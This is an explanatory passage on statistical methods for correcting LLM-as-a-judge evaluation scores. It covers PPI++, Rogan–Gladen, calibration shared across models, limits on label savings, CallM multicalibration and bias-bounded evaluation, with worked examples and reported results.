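The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the calibration set is a random sample of the evaluated model's answers, this wastes information, because the share of good answers in that sample is also an estimate of the model's true rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this information by taking the judge's pass rate on the test items and subtracting the average amount by which the judge overrated the calibration items. If the example judge passes 60% of the calibration answers and people pass 50%, PPI lowers the model's test score by 10 points.

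This can be worse than ignoring the judge if the judge is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a setting, λ, for how much weight to give the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

$\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of calibration answers that people pass, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two sets. If the judge passes more of the test answers than of the calibration answers, the calibration sample probably has, by chance, a slightly lower share of good answers, so the estimate moves up. With λ = 0, only the human labels count, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. The method uses the λ that minimizes the variance, so in large samples its estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

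Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods mathematically. For pass/fail verdicts, no standard method has a smaller variance in large samples than PPI++ with the best λ. Ordinary PPI comes next, and Rogan–Gladen is always the least precise of the three unless the judge is perfect. Maximum likelihood, which fits the true rate and both error rates at once, matches PPI++. (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of maximum likelihood that puts constraints on the judge's error rates.)

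Their formulas give these 95% margins for the example, with 1,000 test items and 200 randomly chosen calibration items. The best λ is about 0.52.

| Method | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Raw score (centred on 60%, not 50%) | ±3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.3 |
| Human labels only | ±6.9 |
| PPI | ±6.8 |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 |

The differences grow as the judge gets worse. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

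They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a tenth of the votes served as the calibration set. In some cases, the 90% intervals around the raw score never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, or more often, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be of much use. The PPI++ intervals were much narrower, at 27 to 30 points, but perhaps no better than using the human votes alone. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, which by the usual formula give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges apparently added little because their J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

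### When the test data differ from the calibration data

PPI and PPI++ assume that the calibration answers and the test answers come from the same population. Rogan–Gladen also works when the two sets have different shares of good answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer it, since developers often label a calibration set once and keep using it while the test data change.

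The table shows what happens to the example when something changes after the evaluator has labelled the calibration set. The calibration set still has 50% good answers, and λ is still 0.52.

| Change in the test data | True rate | Raw score | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| More answers are good | 60% | 66% | 60% | 56% | 53% |
| Specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 | 50% | 65% | 58% | 55% | 53% |

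In the second row, Rogan–Gladen is exactly right and PPI++ is 7 points too low, because it gives so much weight to labels from the old population. In the third row, PPI++ is more accurate. The judge has become more lenient towards bad answers, and Rogan–Gladen counts the resulting rise in scores as a rise in quality and enlarges it. Lee and colleagues' claim that their method stays unbiased under a shift in the data therefore holds only for the kind of shift in the second row. They acknowledge this, and note that the kind in the third row can arise if length, style or the type of prompt affects the judge differently in the two datasets. They suggest correcting short and long answers separately in such cases, and multicalibration extends this approach to many overlapping groups. Chen and colleagues leave both kinds of shift to future work.

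### One correction for two models

The judge's error rates can change with the model being evaluated, just as they can with the questions. This matters for leaderboards because the appeal of Rogan–Gladen is that an evaluator could measure the error rates once and reuse them for every new model, whereas PPI++ needs new labels for each one.

Suppose that two models are equally good, with 50% good answers each, and that the judge passes 90% of the good answers from both. Its specificity is 0.7 for model A but only 0.5 for model B, perhaps because B's wrong answers are better written or because B belongs to the judge's own family. The raw scores are

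$$p_A = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\% \qquad p_B = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$$

so B appears to be 10 points better. If the evaluator has calibration labels only for A, the correction gives A its true 50% and B (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or about 67%. The shared correction has widened a false gap of 10 points to about 17. With labels only for B, the corrected gap would be 25 points. Measuring the error rates separately for each model would give both of them 50%.

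The confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. With 1,000 test items per model and 200 calibration items, the margin on the gap is about ±7.5 points if the two models' results are treated as independent. The reported interval would show B ahead by 9 to 24 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general rule. When two models share one calibration, the false-pass term cancels, and the corrected gap is simply the raw gap divided by J. Any part of the raw gap that comes from the judge treating the models differently gets divided by J too. For a model whose own error rates differ from the borrowed ones by $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$, the bias in the corrected score is

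$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

where J is that of the borrowed calibration. In the example this is −0.5 × (−0.2) / 0.6, or 16.7 points. With J = 0.6, the division multiplies a mismatch by 1.7, and with J = 0.1 by ten.

Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the amplification if models still share a calibration. An unbiased estimate of one model's true rate from another model's labels requires λ = 1/J, and Fiedler shows that the formula then becomes exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimator. This λ grows without limit as the judge gets worse. With a model's own labels, the best λ instead shrinks towards zero, so PPI++ relies increasingly on the human labels.

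Fiedler proposes checking J for each model and ΔJ, the difference between the two J values, before trusting a corrected comparison. In a simulation with a true gap of 5 points and J at 0.3 for the first model, the bias of the shared correction grew as ΔJ increased. At a ΔJ of 0.3, the corrected estimate was further from the true gap than the raw scores were, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels stayed close to its intended coverage throughout.

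### A confident answer in the wrong direction

Fiedler then compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key supplies the reference labels. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions formed the calibration set. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one with no budget for labelling.

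The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
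| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction, which applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge, Mistral Large, had passed 99% of Qwen's good answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the correction estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24% when it was actually 77%.

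Both diagnostics indicated a problem. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero by a wide margin. Correcting each model separately didn't help much either, because dividing by a J of 0.09 left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size by about 10 points. PPI++ depends almost entirely on the labelled third of the questions when the judge is this poor, so the error probably came from an unlucky random split.

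With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the same error was smaller, at −21.8 points. Gemma 4 comes from the same model series as Gemma 3 but didn't favour it overall. It failed more of Gemma 3's good answers than of Qwen's, but also passed more of Gemma 3's bad ones.

Mathematics is the more worrying case for the diagnostics. The two models were practically tied, J was moderate for both (0.40 and 0.52), and the interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction reported a clear lead for Qwen. Fiedler's bias formula attributes about 5 points of the error in Gemma's score to the mismatch in error rates, far more than the true gap of 0.3 points between the models. The calibration set did show a difference in sensitivity, since the judge passed 89% of Gemma's good answers and 95% of Qwen's, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. But ΔJ also includes the difference in specificity, which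 was much less certain. Fiedler therefore calls J and ΔJ warning signs, not a test that a comparison can pass, and recommends publishing them with their confidence intervals.

The gap between two raw scores can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large marked 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's as correct, when only 33% and 31% were. Both scores were 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled and the raw gap of 2.5 points was almost exactly the true one.

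*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) extends the analysis to successive versions of an AI agent, where a developer might reuse the old version's calibration for the new one. It shows that a raw comparison can change sign only if the judge treating the two versions differently shifts the pass rate by more than J times the true gap. For the biology comparison, with Qwen's J of 0.38 and a true gap of 4.8 points, a shift of under 2 points in the wrong direction would have been enough. The paper also points out that a judge's overall J may be too high for this purpose, because the comparison depends on how well it judges the tasks that only one version solves, and those may be the hardest to judge.

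Separate calibration removes this bias but needs more labels than many evaluators have. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the scores for two experimental conditions separately, with 48 labelled items for each, and the interval for the difference between the conditions included zero. According to the paper, more labels would narrow the interval but wouldn't show that the labelled items represent those in the main comparison.

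### How many labels a judge can save

The judge is meant to reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reduction is small when the evaluated model is at least as good as the judge, as is usual when a developer tests a new leading model.

Without correction, a judge's errors can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model X gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. X agrees with the judge on the 80 and on the 15 questions that both get wrong, so it scores 95. Y scores only 85, although it is the better model, because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong. Real models' correct answers don't overlap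 this neatly, but when Llama 3 70B labelled MMLU with 79% accuracy, the ranking of the ten best models was badly scrambled.

Correction with human labels solves this problem, and the remaining issue is cost. Dorner and colleagues measure the saving by a factor τ. If 100 labels plus the judge's verdicts are as precise as 150 labels alone, τ is 1.5. They prove that for pass/fail verdicts no unbiased method has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best λ, and that

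$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For the judge in the running example, ρ² is 0.375 and the limit is 1.6. Its 200 human labels can never be worth more than 320, however many answers the judge grades. With 1,000 test items they are worth about 290.

By the main theorem, ρ² is at most one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. Then τ is at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

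When a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, a judge that agrees with the human labels 90% of the time makes 10 errors, as many as there are bad answers. If the judge catches all 10 bad answers, it must also reject 10 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong, and τ is 1.8. If it instead accepts 95% of the good answers but catches only 45% of the bad ones (a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.45), its agreement is still 90% but τ is only about 1.2. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed, and Dorner and colleagues show that the reduction can be zero at any level of agreement below 100%.

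The result depends on several assumptions:

- The human verdicts are pass or fail, and so are the judge's. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for PPI++.
- The evaluator picks the answers to label at random, without concentrating on cases where the judge seems unsure.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.
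- The judge's agreement with the labels is no higher than the model's true score. This stands for "the judge is no better than the model", which makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Checking a proof or a citation can be much easier than finding it, and a judge with access to the right answer has an easier task than the model it evaluates. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to such cases. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on the factor rises to 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, to 20. Weak models can also be evaluated with fewer human labels, since a judge can be far more reliable than they are.

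In the experiments, the factor usually stayed below 2 even where the theorem didn't require it. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On MMLU it was often much lower, and with pass/fail verdicts it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor a little, to slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B when the larger Llama 3.1 405B was the judge. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each, which breaks the assumption of uniform sampling, also rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

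## Multicalibration: correcting many biases at once, including unnamed ones

Correcting a model's overall pass rate leaves the judge's individual verdicts unchanged, and the correction can be inaccurate when the judge treats some answers differently from others. Multicalibration instead adjusts the judge's confidence in each comparison, correcting for many overlapping groups of comparisons at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, from October 2026, presents CallM, a version of multicalibration for judges. CallM can reduce biases that nobody has named, but only if they show up in the numerical description of the answers that it uses.

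### Right on average and wrong in every group

*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration with weather forecasts. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, it rains on exactly 80% of the days when the forecast chance of rain is 80%. Similarly, a judge is calibrated if people prefer the first answer in 80% of the comparisons where the judge is 80% confident in it.

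This invented judge has 80% confidence in the first answer in each of 1,000 comparisons:

| | Comparisons | Judge's confidence | People prefer the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is longer | 500 | 80% | 350 (70%) |
| First answer is shorter | 500 | 80% | 450 (90%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 80% | 800 (80%) |

The judge is calibrated overall, but it is 10 points too confident in the first answer when that answer is longer and 10 points too doubtful when it is shorter. Multicalibration requires the judge's confidence to be calibrated within each group, so it would change a confidence of 80% to 70% when the first answer is longer and to 90% when it is shorter.

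The judge still picks the first answer every time, because both new figures are above 50%. Correction can change verdicts when the judge's confidence is closer to 50%. Suppose the judge has 55% confidence in the first answer in 200 other comparisons. People prefer that answer in 45 of the 100 cases where it is longer and 65 of the 100 where it is shorter, so the judge is right 110 times. Lowering its confidence to 45% in the cases where the first answer is longer reverses those verdicts, and it is then right 55 + 65 = 120 times.

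Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to make predictions about people fairer. A lender could estimate the same low chance of repaying a loan for every member of a poor community. If that estimate matches the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the members who would repay. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration in every sufficiently large group that a given class of simple rules can pick out. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied the idea to confidence scores for text written by language models.

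CallM's researchers turn three familiar biases into groups of comparisons:

- For length bias, the groups are comparisons where the first answer is longer than the second, shorter, or equally long.
- For family bias, the groups are comparisons where only the first answer, only the second, both or neither come from the judge's model family.
- For position bias, "has a first answer" would describe every comparison. The researchers therefore put the two models' names in alphabetical order and group the comparisons by whether the earlier name's answer appears first or second.

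The groups overlap, since a longer first answer may also come from the judge's family. The judge's bias in a group $g$ is the largest gap between its average confidence and people's actual choices in any band of confidence:

$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y - f \mid \text{group } g,\ f \text{ in band } I\,]\,\big|$$

Here $f$ is the confidence in the first answer, and $Y$ is 1 if people prefer that answer and 0 if they prefer the second. For the longer first answers in the table, the bias is |0.70 − 0.80| = 0.10.

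### From the judge's confidence to an adjusted one

CallM needs a set of comparisons with reference labels, and it works in four steps:

1. The judge reads each comparison once and states its confidence that the first answer is better.
2. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. CallM subtracts one list from the other, which suppresses what the answers have in common, such as their subject. It then compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
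3. A program called MCGrad receives these numbers together with the judge's confidence, and searches for groups of comparisons in which the confidence is systematically too high or too low.
4. MCGrad shifts the confidence in those groups. The adjusted verdict is whichever answer now has more than 50%.

In *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), the search uses decision trees, which divide the comparisons by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the third number is above 0.2. Each tree adds a correction $h$ to the log-odds of the confidence, $\ln(f/(1-f))$. In the table above, lowering the confidence from 80% to 70% lowers the log-odds from 1.39 to 0.85, so $h$ is −0.54.

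A correction can create new errors elsewhere, so MCGrad repeats the search with the adjusted confidence as an input. It stops when another round no longer improves predictions on labelled examples it has set aside. If the first round makes those predictions worse, it keeps the judge's original confidence.

Users don't have to tell MCGrad which groups to look for. If the compressed numbers reflect length, a tree can find the comparisons where the first answer is longer, even if no one has written a rule about length. It could find a preference for cheerful answers in the same way.

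### What the bound promises

MCGrad sees only the embedding and the judge's confidence, while people define biases in terms of the text. The main theorem in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* limits how much bias can remain because of that difference:

$$\text{bias}_g \le \max_I \frac{\alpha\,\tau_h + P(B_I)\,(\lambda_I\varphi_I + \psi_I\chi_I)}{P(g, B_I)}$$

$P(B_I)$ is the share of all comparisons in confidence band $I$, and $P(g, B_I)$ is the share that are also in the group. The numerator has three parts:

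- $\alpha\tau_h$ is the error that the adjustment leaves in $h$, a stand-in for the group that uses only the numbers available to MCGrad.
- $\lambda_I$ is the part of the judge's error that those numbers don't reveal, and $\varphi_I$ is the part of group membership that they don't reveal.
- $\psi_I$ measures how far the stand-in differs from what the numbers do reveal about the group. $\chi_I$ limits the systematic error that is still visible in them.

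The last two parts are products, so each is small if either of its factors is small. CallM can therefore correct the judge's bias on a group it can't identify, provided the embedding shows where the judge goes wrong.

Proposition 1 in the paper covers the case where the embedding reveals neither. Suppose a judge has 50% confidence in every first answer. People prefer the first answer 70% of the time in one half of the comparisons and 30% of the time in the other half, but the embedding is identical for all of them. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall, and $\alpha$ is zero. Yet it is 20 points off in each half, and no adjustment based on that embedding can separate the halves. In the formula, $\lambda\varphi$ is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and dividing by the group's share of 0.5 gives exactly 0.2, the error in each half. A better proof therefore can't remove the term from the bound.

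Dividing by the group's share also weakens the guarantee for rare groups. By the same construction, a judge could be off by as much as 50 points on a group with 5% of the comparisons and still be perfectly calibrated overall.

Researchers can solve this problem for a particular group by naming it. If they add a yes-or-no entry for "the first answer is longer" to MCGrad's input, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ become zero for that group, and only $\alpha\tau$ divided by the group's share remains. Correcting other biases still depends on the embedding.

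A second theorem concerns accuracy. It guarantees a gain of at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|2f^* - 1| \text{ where the verdict changes}\,\big] - 2\alpha(\tau^{\uparrow} + \tau^{\downarrow})$$

where $f^*$ is the adjusted confidence and the second term allows for imperfect calibration. In the example with 200 close calls, half of the verdicts change and their new confidence is 45%, so the first term is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5 points. That is the actual gain, from 110 to 120 correct verdicts.

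### Five datasets

The researchers tested CallM on five datasets. PKU has 73,900 comparisons on safety-related prompts, each labeled with the answer people found more helpful. ArenaExpl has 53,800 comparisons and PPE has 10,200, both labeled by votes from the users who wrote the prompts. RewardBench has about 3,000, with manually checked correct answers instead of votes, and MT-Bench has 709. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, and the researchers counted answers from Meta's Llama models as coming from the same family. They calibrated on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the rest, rotating which fifth was held out and keeping all comparisons on the same prompt together.

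The error measure comes from Guy and colleagues. It sorts a group's comparisons by the judge's confidence, adds up the differences between the labels and the confidence, and takes the largest total over any run of consecutive comparisons. For the group with longer first answers in the table at the start, the total is 50 votes out of 500, or 10%. The measure then scales down the errors of smaller groups, roughly by the square root of their share of the data, because their results are noisier. That group has half the data, so its 10% counts as about 7%. The reported figure is the largest scaled error among the groups.

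The table gives these errors as percentages for the raw judge, Platt scaling, and CallM without named groups. Platt scaling is a much older method that fits one curve from raw to adjusted confidence and applies it to every comparison.

| Dataset | Position: raw / Platt / CallM | Length: raw / Platt / CallM | Family: raw / Platt / CallM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 12.3 / 5.3 / 2.8 | 22.5 / 18.6 / 5.6 | not measurable |
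| ArenaExpl | 16.1 / 5.2 / 3.7 | 16.2 / 9.5 / 4.5 | 16.1 / 3.9 / 2.6 |
| PPE | 15.0 / 5.8 / 5.4 | 16.1 / 11.7 / 7.5 | 15.0 / 5.1 / 4.8 |
| RewardBench | 7.4 / 7.2 / 6.9 | 13.1 / 10.3 / 5.2 | 6.8 / 6.2 / 5.2 |
| MT-Bench | 15.9 / 15.2 / 13.4 | 16.2 / 18.5 / 13.5 | 12.0 / 13.6 / 11.9 |

CallM reduced error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family across the datasets. The reductions varied widely between datasets. Position error fell by 64% to 77% on the three large ones but by only 6% on RewardBench and 15% on MT-Bench.

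The researchers also compared CallM with four methods aimed at particular biases, including averaging the judge's confidence over both orders of the answers and a length regression like AlpacaEval's. CallM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and bias. But averaging over both orders needs no human labels, whereas CallM had about 59,000 for each round of testing on PKU.

Naming the groups helped most with length, where the error fell further, from 5.6% to 2.8% on PKU and from 7.5% to 4.0% on PPE. Position error also fell on all five datasets, while family error hardly changed. MCGrad's trees could already separate the family groups with at least 98% accuracy, although this figure may overstate how well they do so if most comparisons contain no answer from the judge's family.

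CallM also worked with a second judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, and with embeddings from a small separate model. A developer could therefore use it with a judge available only through a paid interface, though length error was higher with the separate embeddings on every dataset.

### How much of the improvement comes from multicalibration

Platt scaling does not use group information, yet it reduced position error by a median of 57% and family error by 37%. It reduced length error by a median of only 21%, compared with 60% for CallM. Most of the improvement in position and family error therefore seems to come from correcting the judge's overall confidence, and the search for groups seems to matter mainly for length.

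The raw errors are further evidence of this. On ArenaExpl, the raw judge's error is 16.11% for both position and family. Guy and colleagues' measure includes the whole dataset as one of the groups, so the whole dataset probably had the largest error both times. If so, the figure is weak evidence about either bias.

Earlier studies disagree about whether multicalibration is worth the trouble. According to Tax and colleagues, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* found that isotonic regression, another method that applies one curve to all cases, was often competitive with multicalibration. In their own tests on 11 datasets, mostly of census and financial records, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, while isotonic regression reduced it by about 10%.

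CallM raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, for instance from 63% to 69% on PKU and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench. Platt scaling raised it by only 1 or 2 points on each dataset. The additional gain may not all come from reducing bias, because MCGrad is trained on a description of the answers along with the human labels and can learn directly which kinds of answer people prefer. CallM is therefore partly a second, smaller judge trained on those labels.

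To test for unnamed biases, the researchers divided the comparisons into 1,000 groups based on the embeddings of the prompts and answers. CallM reduced the largest error among them by a median of about 52%. This is good evidence that CallM can correct errors in groups nobody has specified. However, groups built this way are always visible in the embeddings, so the test can't reveal the hidden kind of bias that Proposition 1 describes.

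### No strong evidence of bias

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* reports that CallM left "no strong evidence of miscalibration" in 12 of the 14 combinations, and in all 14 when the groups were named. The threshold for strong evidence is an error 4.71 times the expected noise. For a single group, chance alone would produce such an error about once in 100,000 tests.

*Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (Tygert, 2022) gives a formula that puts the usual 5% significance threshold at about 2.5. Without named groups, ten of CallM's 14 results are above that. Each result is the largest value among several groups, which makes a high value more likely by chance, but six are still above 3.0, roughly the right threshold for five groups.

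Each test portion of MT-Bench has only about 142 comparisons, so even a large error is hard to distinguish from noise. CallM's three errors there are 12% to 13%, its highest on any dataset, yet all pass the test, as do the raw judge's errors of 12% to 16%. On PKU, by contrast, a length error of 5.6% fails. Tax and colleagues recommend asking separately whether an error is large and whether there is statistical evidence for it.

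More labels would help, but multicalibration needs many. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many labels in the worst case, when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. Ordinary calibration, or multicalibration over a small fixed set of groups, takes about four times as many.

### When the voters are biased

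On every dataset except RewardBench, "correct" means what people preferred. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish bias already in the data from bias that an algorithm adds while learning from it. Multicalibration addresses only the second kind.

Suppose two answers are equally good and one is clearly longer. A judge with no length preference gives each 50%. If voters choose the longer answer 64% of the time, as AlpacaEval's human graders did, CallM corrects the judge for a bias against long answers by raising the judge's confidence in the longer one to 64%. AlpacaEval's length correction would do the opposite, so grading length regression by how well it matches such votes is somewhat unfair.

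The 64% may be enough for a developer who wants to predict votes. A developer who wants to know which answer is more accurate needs labels from people who checked the accuracy, and CallM can then calibrate the judge to those labels. However, its bias measure describes average errors in groups and doesn't show what caused them. A judge could be calibrated in both position groups and still change individual verdicts when someone swaps the answers.

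### Rare groups and new models

The error measure gives rare groups little weight. If a group makes up 1% of the comparisons and the judge's confidence is off by 20 points, the error counts as about 2%, smaller than nearly every error in the table. A low figure therefore doesn't rule out a serious bias against, say, answers in an uncommon language. The researchers caution that CallM may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

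The same applies to models missing from the calibration data. The researchers used separate prompts for calibration and testing but didn't separate the models, and MT-Bench has answers from only six, so the results don't show how well the adjustment works for a newly released model with a different style. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse when the data change after calibration. A leaderboard using CallM would need some human labels for each new model to check whether the adjustment still works.

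## Bias-bounded evaluation: a stated limit on how far bias can move a score

The bound in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* limits the gap between a judge's confidence and people's preferences, so checking it requires human labels. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a guarantee that doesn't require them. Whoever runs the evaluation picks a kind of change that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer, and measures how far it moves the judge's scores. The method then adjusts the scores so that such a change has only a small, stated probability of moving them by more than a stated tolerance.

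The method compares the judge's scores with the same judge's scores on altered copies, never with the scores the answers deserve. It therefore doesn't prove that the judge is unbiased, despite the title.

### Tolerance, failure probability and sensitivity

The judge scores each of the $d$ answers in a fixed test set $D$, giving a list of scores $f(D)$. A random procedure $T$, which the paper calls a neighbor generator, produces altered copies of the test set. Each copy $D'$ has one answer changed in a way that preserves everything the grading criteria cover.

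The distance between two lists of scores, $\|f(D) - f(D')\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the judge scores each answer separately, only one score can differ, and the distance is simply the change in that score. The root-mean-square sensitivity summarises these changes over many random copies:

$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(D) - f(D')\|^2}$$

Suppose reformatting an answer changes its score by one point in 10 copies out of 100 and not at all in the other 90. The sensitivity is then √(10/100), or about 0.32.

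Let $M(D)$ be the adjusted scores that the evaluator publishes. They are "average bias-bounded" with tolerance $\tau$ and failure probability $\delta$ if

$$\Pr\big[\,\|M(D) - M(D')\| > \tau\,\big] \le \delta$$

With $\tau$ = 0.5 and $\delta$ = 0.01, a random alteration moves the scores by more than half a point at most 1% of the time. The word "average" refers to the random choice of alteration. Feuer and colleagues rejected a worst-case guarantee because a single alteration might move a score across the whole scale, and the method would then have to allow for that much movement everywhere.

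### The algorithm

1. The judge scores the original test set.
2. The evaluator generates a number of altered copies, has the judge score them, and calculates $\Delta^*$.
3. The evaluator shrinks every score $x$ towards a centre $\mu$, replacing it with $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\mu$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. This multiplies the sensitivity by $\alpha$.
4. The evaluator checks that $\alpha\Delta^*\sqrt{2/\delta}$ is below $\tau$. If it isn't, the scores need more shrinking.
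5. The evaluator calculates the largest permitted amount of random noise, $\sigma_{\max}$, from the part of the tolerance that is left over:

$$\sigma_{\max} = \frac{\tau - \alpha\Delta^*\sqrt{2/\delta}}{\sqrt{2\big(d + 2\sqrt{d\ln(2/\delta)} + 2\ln(2/\delta)\big)}}$$

6. The evaluator adds to each score a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_{\max}$ or less, and publishes the result.

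The square root in step 4 comes from Markov's inequality. If the average squared change is $\Delta^{*2}$, the share of changes larger than some size $a$ can't exceed $\Delta^{*2}/a^2$. Setting $a$ to $\Delta^*\sqrt{2/\delta}$ limits that share to at most $\delta/2$. The other half of $\delta$ covers the chance that the noise is unusually large.

Step 4 is hard to satisfy without shrinkage. For $\tau$ = 0.5 and $\delta$ = 0.01, √(2/0.01) is about 14.1, so the measured sensitivity must be below 0.5/14.1, or about 0.035. If a judge gives whole-number scores, an irrelevant change must move the score by one point in fewer than one in 800 cases.

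Even strong judges are far from meeting this limit. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers. If each reversal counted as one point, the sensitivity would be 0.38, about 11 times the limit.

### The Arena-Hard-Auto experiment

Feuer and colleagues tested the method on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. To measure sensitivity to formatting, they had language models rewrite the answers while keeping nearly the same meaning. They also ran each judge five times on unchanged answers to measure its random variation.

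*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduces another measure, "schematic" sensitivity. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the paper's judges compared each answer with a base model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The paper used a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five scores. The sensitivity is the square root of the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained, so it is 0 if the five scores fully account for the verdict.

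The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings, and most combinations of judge and bias exceeded 80%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and schematic sensitivity as the bias, the correlation was nearly perfect.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for some of the settings and results. The tolerance is 0.5 in the abstract and the figure captions but 0.05 in the list of experimental settings. The failure probability is 0.01 in the abstract and 0.03 in one caption. For QwQ-32B and formatting, the correlation is 88% in a caption and 81% in the text. The settings make a large difference to what the judge must achieve before any shrinkage:

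| Tolerance τ | Failure probability δ | Sensitivity must be below | One-point changes must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.061 | 1 in 267 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0035 | 1 in 80,000 |

### The noise doesn't provide the guarantee

Feuer and colleagues borrowed the idea of adding noise from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing whether a particular person is in the data. Differential privacy requires a minimum amount of noise, enough to hide one person's effect on the result. The theorem for judges instead holds for any amount of noise up to a maximum.

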